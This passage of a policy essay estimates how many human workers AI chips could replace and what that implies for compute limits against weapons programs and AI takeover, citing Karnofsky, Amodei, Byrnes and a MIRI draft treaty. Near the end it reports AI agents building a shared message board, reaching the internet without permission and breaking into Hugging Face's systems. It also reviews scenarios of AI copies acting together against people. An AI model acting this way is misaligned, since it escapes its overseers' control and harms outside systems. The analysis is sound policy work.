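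The ranges are wide, but they may still be too narrow. Righetti's starting figure is 89,000 capable people, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. The lower of the two expert estimates Olvera collected was at most 70 people in the United States. That estimate is for a somewhat different question, but replacing 89,000 with 70 would cut the estimated risk more than a thousandfold. The agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is limited reassurance, because they reviewed his report before giving their own numbers.

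The Active Site trial fell far short of the first threshold. Success on the main measure was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and a standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% range of about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A ten-point gain is therefore unlikely for beginners with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work. The result is only weak evidence about 2026 models or people with more time.

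Other forecasters expect a smaller effect for a given gain in skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts.

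Righetti's six quantities do not include the number of AI copies. Coaching a beginner takes very little computing power. Participants with AI in the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 92,000 tokens at Epoch AI's figure of 4,000 tokens per message. At that rate, a single chip producing 40 million tokens a day could serve more than 400 people. Heavier use might not have helped, since the trial found no clear link between participants' token use and their success on the one task where this was analyzed.

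## Whether many copies work as well as many people

The number of AI copies matters little for coaching beginners, but it matters for the design, analysis and planning that AI would do itself. The chip counts for that work depend on the argument's fourth premise, that a developer can add copies of a model as a program adds staff. If that premise is false, chips calculated to equal 10,000 scientists might do far less work than 10,000 scientists would.

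### Copies, speed and ability

Someone who wants more cognitive work from AI can run more copies, run each copy faster, or use a more capable model. A count of worker-equivalents combines all three in one number. Suppose three groups can each do 1,000 worker-days of ordinary work in a day. Group A has 1,000 copies that work at human speed. Group B has ten copies, each 100 times as fast. Group C has one copy that works at human speed but does in one step what takes the others 1,000.

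| Job | A: 1,000 slow copies | B: 10 fast copies | C: 1 abler copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate tasks of one worker-day each | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1,000 one-day steps, each needing the result of the last | 1,000 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| A problem that only the abler copy can solve | Never | Never | 1 day |

On the job with 1,000 steps that must be done in order, only one copy can work at a time, whether there are 1,000 slow copies or ten fast ones. Real differences in ability are smaller than in this invented example, but groups with the same total capacity can still finish at very different times.

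Buying more chips mostly lets a group run more copies of a model. It does little to speed up each copy, whose speed depends on how quickly the hardware can produce one token after another. A model's ability depends mainly on its training, so a group that has only obtained a finished model can't raise it much by running more copies, though letting the model reason for longer helps somewhat.

Today's agents work faster than people. One agent can write about as much text in 24 hours as a researcher writes in 11 days, so matching the output of 10,000 researchers would take about 900 agents running at once. It is easier to divide a job among 900 workers than among 10,000, but few jobs can be divided even 900 ways.

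### Why some work can't be split

Some steps have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of lowering the cost of each robot a factory makes. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, and probably repeat this several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting engineers test many changes at once.

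Extra workers may also repeat what others have done. Unlike a second factory, which doubles output, a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising leads and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents will try about 63 of the leads, because many will pick the same ones. A thousand agents will try nearly all 100, which is only 1.6 times as many leads for ten times as many agents.

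A coordinator could prevent this by assigning leads, but dividing the problem, keeping the parts consistent and combining the results also takes work. If 1,000 agents each write a 1,000-token report and every agent reads every report, they write a million tokens in total and read a billion. A summary would cut the reading, but the agents would then miss whatever it left out.

### The most that extra copies can save

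Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's Law to work out how much faster a job finishes when only part of it speeds up. Let f be the share of the job's original time that can be shortened, and s the factor by which that part speeds up. (In the formula for chips, s meant the share of labor that AI could do.) The rest of the job still takes 1 − f of the original time, and the faster part now takes f/s, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

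1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If 80% of a job can be sped up, making that part 10 times as fast makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up the part 100-fold makes the whole job 4.8 times as fast, and 1,000-fold makes it 4.98 times as fast. The whole job never becomes five times as fast, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before.

The invented program took two years and 200 person-years. If a fifth of the two years went to steps that extra copies can't shorten, the program would need almost five months no matter how many chips it had, although simple division suggested that 120 chips could do its cognitive work in a month. To finish in six months, four times as fast as before, the program would have to do the other steps 16 times as fast. That would take about 80 chips, while simple division gives 20.

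A headcount doesn't give f, because it measures labor and f is a share of time. Cognitive work was about 16% of the Manhattan Project's labor by the higher estimate. If it had also accounted for 16% of the project's duration, unlimited AI would have made the project only 1.2 times as fast. The true share of time, which nobody appears to have calculated, could be much higher or lower, because scientists, builders and plant operators worked at the same time and sometimes waited for one another.

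### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

Amdahl's Law treats the divisible share of a job as fixed, while Trammell's model allows it to grow as people invent better ways of dividing work. He developed the model to correct the standard economic models of automated research, in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by either the supply of researchers and equipment or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology is the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. If current methods can keep only 1,000 researchers usefully busy, then 10,000 researchers achieve no more than 1,000 would. Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents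 so that one project can use more computing power at once.

Trammell mainly asked whether AI that improves AI research would make progress ever faster. The standard models predict that it would if AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort spent on them has grown. He found that the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Progress after AI automates research |
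|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | Accelerates as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | May grow at a higher rate, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. AI could reverse this by making researchers plentiful very quickly. He notes that the point at which extra researchers stop helping has barely been studied, and suggests looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period.

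A weapons benchmark depends on how many workers a project can use at once, not on how that limit grows over time. Historical staffs give some idea of the limit because they already had to coordinate their work. If the Manhattan Project employed about 12,000 people in cognitive work at a time, the work could be divided among that many people, at least with the inefficiency the project tolerated. Replacing them with 12,000 AI worker-equivalents over the same three years requires only that the AI coordinate about as well as they did. Doing the work in three months would take 144,000 worker-equivalents at once, and no record shows that the project could have used so many.

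The chip counts for the three programs are therefore more reliable than the one-month example, because they match the number of people who worked at one time. Chip counts become less reliable as the deadline gets shorter. For Biopreparat, even the historical staff is doubtful evidence that so many people can work usefully at once, because secrecy kept its groups from sharing results and some of the 9,000 scientists and engineers may have contributed very little.

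### Jones's model of research bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones examined a related limit, the tasks that AI can't do at all. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project as a large set of tasks that all contribute to one result, such as a new drug. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. If r is the output of each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

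(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ (theta) measures how easily good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and enormous output on one task raises the total enormously. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the weakest tasks. Two equally important tasks with an output of 1 each have an average of 1 under either rule. If the output of one task rises without limit, the ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

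Amdahl's Law corresponds to a θ of −1, but Jones gets larger gains from that value because he also lets a laboratory move money between tasks. Suppose machines and other non-labor inputs take a third of the budget and become infinitely productive. Removing the time they take speeds up the work 1.5-fold, as in Amdahl's Law. The laboratory can also move that third of its budget to the remaining human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5, so progress per dollar rises 2.25-fold.

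The table shows the most that AI could add in several of Jones's examples. Each assumes a θ of −1 and unlimited productivity at the tasks AI performs.

| What AI does | Increase in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-labor tasks, with the rest left to other equipment | 1.44-fold |
| All of the non-labor tasks | 2.25-fold |
| All of the non-labor tasks and a quarter of the human ones | 4-fold |
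| All of the non-labor tasks and 90% of the human ones | 225-fold |

In this model, adding copies has roughly the same effect as making AI more productive, since both raise output only on tasks that AI can already do. The table therefore shows what a group would gain even from unlimited copies. Jones applies the model to Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and finds that millions of AI geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold if people still have to do more than half of the human tasks away from a computer.

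Jones supports a low θ with a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. The study compared teams of different people, so its estimates might not hold for AI. Jones also argues from experience in his own field, economics. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

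Jones expects AI's effect to differ by field. It could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but it might do much less for drug development or particle physics. A weapons program that needs factories and skilled manual workers is more like drug development than mathematics. If infinitely productive AI took over 16% of the tasks in a project previously done entirely by people, Jones's formula would give a gain of about 1.4-fold. This is only an illustration, because he built the model for research, not construction.

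### When numbers can't replace ability

A large group of average researchers can sometimes do what one exceptional researcher can. If each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. But this works only if each attempt has some chance of success and someone can recognize the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

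A mathematical proof or a piece of software is often easy to check, so many attempts can make up for a low success rate. A plan for building a plant is much harder to check without building the plant, so having 1,000 plans helps little if a group can't tell the good ones from the bad.

Ability also matters more in long jobs, because errors accumulate. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes a job with 20 necessary steps 36% of the time, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Adding more of the less accurate workers can close the gap only if they catch mistakes before they matter, and that may require the judgment they lack.

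Copies of one model are also far from independent, so if the model has misunderstood something, most of its copies will probably make the same mistake. In the laboratory trial with beginners, several of the mid-2025 models' planning errors came from such misunderstandings, and asking 100 copies instead of one might have produced the same bad advice 100 times. Trammell argues that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. He expects developers will eventually train AI teams that think more diversely than human teams, but says that today's copies are much more alike.

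If Ord is right that the plutonium bomb depended on von Neumann, Teller and Kistiakowsky, the several thousand other scientists on the project could not have replaced them. A chip count for the Manhattan Project therefore depends on the assumption that each copy of the model is good enough for the hardest tasks, not only the average ones. If the model could not do the hardest tasks, increasing the number of chips from 300 to 300,000 would not get them done.

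### What copies do better than people

AI has advantages in coordination. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and project notes, and they can share code and experiment records. If a model had the knowledge that Vector's virologists took years to acquire, every copy would have it from the start.

A group running its own copies could also let them all read the same records, which secrecy prevented in the Soviet program. But the records might be inaccurate, since an agent can report success on a task it failed, as some Soviet staff did.

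Trammell accepts that replacing people with AI could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. He argues that this number would still be limited, because the copies would need to choose different tasks, learn from one another's results and wait for experiments. The copies' advantages over people are a good reason to think that AI would waste less labor than a human staff of the same size, but they don't show that 100,000 copies would achieve ten times as much as 10,000.

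### About 950 agents and one enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a search that used many agents. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says Claude found the pattern with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

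*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to look through a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions used 215.6 million tokens, narrowed about 200,000 groups of enzymes to 3,564 candidates for closer study, and produced 19 reports for people to read.

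The discovery came from a side investigation, in which one agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme and compared it with known systems and the published literature.

The figure of about 950 agents is closer to a count of everyone hired over a project than to its peak staff, because agents started and finished throughout the search. At 66 tokens a second, the speed of Claude Opus 4.8, an average of about 42 agents writing without stopping could have produced all 215.6 million tokens in 21.5 hours. The real average was probably different, because agents also wait for programs to run and the total may include text they read. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the search was equivalent to at most about 430 researcher-days, or less than two person-years.

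A search like this is close to the best case for adding copies, because agents can examine thousands of candidates separately and each new agent improves the odds that one will notice something. But Anthropic reported only one search, at one size. Without a comparison between, say, 95 agents and 950, nobody can tell whether a tenth as many would have found the same pattern.

The human role is also in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic's technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but that its six authors directed the analysis in the next phase while Claude wrote and ran the code. People also did all the laboratory work. Amodei wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's.

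Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, disputes that the discovery was new. He told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

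Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), but thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

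If Mestre is right, agents found in a day a pattern that a small human team had already found over years. But his team also worked on other questions during those years, so the two periods aren't directly comparable. If Finkelstein is right, the agents replaced much of the labor of searching but not the expertise of the people who chose the question and judged the reports. The scientific work is also unfinished, since Anthropic still doesn't know what the enzyme system does.

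### One researcher and a broken signature scheme

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports a very different case, in which one researcher and the Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

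"One model" here almost certainly means more than one running agent. A single agent writing at 66 tokens a second would produce about 14 million tokens in 60 hours. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, with output making up 6% to 21% of the cost, $100,000 would buy 300 million to 1 billion output tokens, enough to keep 20 to 70 agents writing the whole time. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, the same money would still have paid for 4 to 15 agents. Across both prices, this much text corresponds to between half a person-year and eight person-years of research by Chan and colleagues' measure.

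HAWK is the better evidence that ability can matter more than the number of people. Outside experts had two years to find the weakness and did not, while one researcher with a capable model found it in less than three days of computing. But Anthropic's result doesn't show how much time those experts spent on HAWK, and reviewers with other work may have spent fewer hours on it than the model did. It also doesn't show how much the finding depended on the researcher, who had to choose a promising target and understand the results.

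Cryptography suits AI unusually well because the work is done on a computer and a researcher can test whether an attack succeeds. The HAWK and enzyme results are also successes that a company chose to publish. Without a count of the attempts that found nothing, an analyst can't say how many agents or how much money a typical discovery of either kind would take.

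## What the numbers imply for limits on computing power

Limiting how many AI chips any one company, group or person controls might prevent a catastrophe, depending on how much labor it would take to cause one. An actor with few chips can't run enough AI to do the work of tens of thousands of skilled people, but almost any limit a government could enforce would leave enough chips to match a team of 100 or run one very able system.

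Writers on AI risk disagree about which is closer to the truth. Most are thinking of AI systems that act on their own, not people who use AI to build weapons, so their arguments apply only partly to weapons programs.

### Danger from a very large population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumed a human-level system that takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. A developer that had just finished training could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed, rather than predicted, that the copies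 would work together against people.

A limit on chips would have a large effect in this scenario. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies, so 300 million copies would need 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's stock at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. An actor limited to 100,000 H100s could run about a million copies. Karnofsky also considered a world where human-level AI had only a small share of the chips. He thought a few copies could still earn money and rent more computing power, so a limit would have to cover rented chips too.

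Amodei makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects the chips that trained it to be able to run millions of copies. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such people, and thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. Epoch AI's median is about 15 workers per chip, so running 50 million workers would take 3.4 million chips, twice OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

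Not all of the dangers Amodei describes depend on having many AI copies. He separately lists destruction by terrorists, in which an existing group gets help from some of the geniuses, and a handful of copies might be enough for that.

### Danger from a few copies

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that needing many copies would not hold a dangerous system back for long. The hard part is getting computers to do something at all, and speed and volume soon follow. Speech recognition and video processing, for example, required the most powerful machines for only a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that once a model exists that could take over the world with a million copies, a million copies will soon be running.

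They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI around then was 7 million worker-equivalents, or 35 per instance. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on such counts because they doubt that an AI instance will ever be much like a person.

They predict what will happen if developers can keep adding chips. A strict limit on computing power could prevent a capable model from being run in many copies, but only if the limit took effect before the model existed and applied to the developer that trained it, which would probably own more chips than anyone else with the model.

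Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended a more extreme view in January 2023. He gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming computer could run a system with John von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed, once researchers knew how to build such a system and had spent a few years making it efficient.

Byrnes estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each second. At one arithmetic operation per signal, that is at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the time, can do 8.3 × 10¹³. By comparing the brain's language areas with language models, Byrnes also estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. The card can hold all of it in memory and read it 100 times a second.

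Critics replied that chips handle the brain's sparse wiring inefficiently, or that each synapse needs about 1,000 operations a second instead of one. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is thousands of times Byrnes's figure and would require 300 H100s per copy. Byrnes's estimate remains untested because nobody has built the kind of system he had in mind. Running one copy of a leading model in 2026 still takes a few dozen chips.

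Karnofsky and Byrnes both assume that each copy of an AI system needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky uses this figure to show how many copies a large developer could run, but Byrnes is concerned with how few it might take to do harm. He thinks that one or a few copies with von Neumann's ability could probably cause a catastrophe such as a new pandemic, and that anyone with a gaming computer might run them. Such a system would still need people or machines to do its laboratory work. But if Byrnes is right about the hardware, a limit on chips could not keep such systems out of private hands. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 of these gaming cards by the time he wrote, and about 12 of them match one H100.

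### A proposed limit of 16 chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and restricts research on more efficient AI methods. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to one another, or work together on the same task.

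Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s mainly with training in mind. They would require approval for any training run above 10²² operations and ban runs above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the higher one in two years. A secret project with that many chips could therefore train small models, but training a large one would be impractical.

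They also considered how the limit would affect the public and inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though they say it might have to drop to eight chips.

The table compares how easily they judge governments could find a cluster with how many workers it could replace at Epoch AI's median rate.

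| Chips in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | Probably easy to find | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 15,000 |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 1,500 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 230 |

Matching the Manhattan Project's cognitive staff of 5,000 to 12,000 people at a time would take about 340 to 820 chips at the same rate. Scher and colleagues are unsure that governments could find clusters of that size. A limit that governments could easily enforce, such as 10,000 chips, would allow more than ten times as much cognitive labor as the project used.

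The reasons for choosing 16 do not concern how many workers the chips could replace, and the draft would not limit how many workers AI could replace inside declared facilities. Inspectors there would check that nobody was training a prohibited model, but operators could keep running existing ones. Scher and colleagues say this is deliberate, because their plan is to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They accept that if a model could already cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use.

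They also concede that governments could not stop people from using the capable models that developers have already released for download. At least some of these can run within the 16-chip limit. GLM-5.2, for example, runs on about ten H100-equivalents.

### How many workers fit under the limit

The rates used earlier to convert workers into chips can also convert chips into workers. The ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval give a low and a high estimate of the number of workers equivalent to 16 chips. The last two columns compare these estimates with the approximate staff of Aum's chemical program and the upper estimate of the number of Manhattan Project scientists.

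| Estimate | Workers per chip | Workers on 16 chips | Enough for a staff of 100? | Enough for a staff of 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 13 | No | No |
| Middle | 15 | 230 | Yes | No |
| High | 625 | 10,000 | Yes | Barely |

Chan and colleagues' central figures imply that 16 chips could run about 670 AI workers. An estimate from the token use of real agents in 2026, including the computing needed to process everything they read, is 50 to 260 workers, close to the middle estimate. The high estimate therefore looks unlikely for today's agents.

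A limit of 16 chips would rule out a catastrophe that needed 20,000 workers at once under all three estimates, but it would rule out one that needed 100 only under the low estimate.

The middle estimate may overstate what a small group could do, because it comes from the data centers of a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that a provider serving a large open model would use racks of 72 linked chips. The draft agreement gives a rack of that type as an example of a cluster above its limit. A group with 16 ordinary chips would probably get fewer tokens from each chip, and would have to use a model small enough to fit on them.

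A limit on chips restricts only the rate of work, so it hinders a group with a deadline more than one that can wait. At the middle estimate, 16 chips would take about 65 years to supply the 15,000 person-years that the Manhattan Project's scientists worked. In five years they would supply about 1,200 person-years, at least six times the labor of Aum Shinrikyo's whole chemical staff.

Limits on computing power would hardly delay work that takes little labor. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 in usage over 60 hours. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, that buys the computing needed to write 5 billion tokens. A chip that writes 40 million tokens a day, the rate implied by Epoch AI's median, would need 125 days. Sixteen chips would need about eight days, while the attack took two and a half. The estimate is rough because prices include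 a profit margin and a larger model needs more computing per token, but even if it is off by several times in either direction, sixteen chips would still need less than a year.

### Chips that someone else owns

A group can get AI labor without owning chips by paying a company that runs a model for many customers, as most users do. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites Google's chief executive as saying that the company's services were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier.

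Buying 100 worker-equivalents this way would cost very roughly $2 million to $9 million a year, based on the token use and prices of 2026 agents. Aum had about $1 billion. Limiting the number of chips a customer owns would not affect these purchases, so providers would have to refuse dangerous requests, check who their customers are and watch for suspicious use. A group that ran a downloaded model on its own chips would avoid all three safeguards.

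A limit on leading developers alone would also leave out most chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably use less than half of the world's total. Other companies own or use the rest, and any of them might rent chips to a customer.

### More workers on the same chips each year

A fixed number of chips does more work each year because better software keeps reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. They report that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so the largest cluster that governments could safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they propose restricting AI research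 partly to prevent this.

Suppose that the computing power needed to run a model also fell threefold a year. Sixteen chips could replace 230 workers now, about 700 after one year, 2,100 after two and 6,300 after three. To hold an actor to 230 workers, governments would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After five years, 230 workers of today's quality would fit on a single RTX 4090. This is roughly Byrnes's starting point, though his system would be far more able than today's workers.

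The fall could be much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at the current pace would increase the number of automated researchers 100-fold over months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A 100-fold gain would raise the middle estimate for 16 chips from 230 workers to 23,000, more than the Manhattan Project employed in cognitive work at any one time.

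Prices for the best models have not fallen in the same way. If a dangerous task needs the best model available, falling prices for older abilities won't help an attacker until a cheaper model can do the task.

### More computing for each answer

A second trend can reduce the number of copies. Models often do better when they use more computing power on each question, mainly by reasoning longer before answering. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a GovAI report, Ord (2025) examined what would happen if most future progress came from this *inference scaling* instead of larger training runs.

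If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. The 230 workers on 16 chips would become about two. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a software task that takes an engineer an hour for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. With 100 times as much computing, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might therefore cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments time to study them before they became common.

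Inference scaling makes a limit on chips more effective against Karnofsky's and Amodei's scenarios, which need very large numbers of copies. It would delay the effect of falling costs, but not for long. If running costs fell threefold a year, they would offset a hundredfold increase in computing per task in a little over four years.

A small group that wants only a few very good answers, by contrast, can use an enormous amount of computing on each one. Ord notes that this could raise some misuse risks, because a weaker model that the group has stolen or downloaded might be good enough for a few important tasks. He gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training. With 10,000 times as much computing per answer, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷.

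Even that much extra computing would fit under a limit of 16 chips. An answer that normally takes 4,000 tokens would take 40 million. If 16 chips could split the work evenly, they could generate that many in about an hour and a half.

Ord says that performance often stops improving after a few orders of magnitude of extra computing, that raising this ceiling takes substantial research, and that the gains are largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Experimental work may benefit too. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret AI experiments, ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a version that forced it to keep thinking between experiments. Its score rose with the number of tokens it used. But AI experiments can be run on a computer, so the result is only indirect evidence about fields where a group would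 have to test an answer in a laboratory or a factory.

### Harms without a comparable staff

One objection is that a benchmark based on weapons programs covers only a small part of what people fear from AI. Amodei lists five kinds of risk: AI systems that pursue their own goals, people who use AI to destroy, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. Only the second closely resembles the Manhattan Project, Biopreparat or Aum. Chan and colleagues worry about AI systems that sabotage the training of their successors and about leaders who use AI to escape the usual checks on their power. No historical payroll shows how much labor either would take.

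Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests set up a shared message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. If all the agents had been writing without pause at 66 tokens a second, they would have needed about 170 chips. That figure measures the computing they could have used, not the minimum needed for a break-in. The number of people who worked on an atomic bomb does not help determine that minimum.

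A limit on chips would probably prevent some of the harms on the list better than others. Mass unemployment caused by AI would take many millions of worker-equivalents, so a strict limit on everyone's chips could prevent it, but it would also eliminate most of AI's economic benefits. A disinformation campaign could run on a few old chips, as Puri calculated, so no practical limit would stop it.

Despite the objection, headcounts still provide evidence about one important class of catastrophe, in which people build a weapon with AI's help. Some of the main danger thresholds in AI policy, including Anthropic's CBRN levels, cover that class. Records of real programs are also better evidence than guesses about systems that nobody has built.

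The headcount of a successful program gives only an upper bound on the labor needed, so it can show that a limit on chips is too loose but not that it is strict enough. Sixteen chips can probably replace all of the cognitive labor in Aum's chemical program, so a sixteen-chip limit would not stop a similar group from getting that much help. Sixteen chips would supply far less labor than the Manhattan Project's cognitive staff did, but nobody knows whether a later program would need that much.

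Most of the Manhattan Project's labor went into building and running plants, which suggests that controls on materials and industrial plants would do more than limits on chips to prevent the development of nuclear weapons. The Soviet biological weapons program's labor is too loose an upper bound on the labor needed to make weapons that could kill thousands of people in one attack to show whether a limit of 16 or 1,000 chips would stop anyone.
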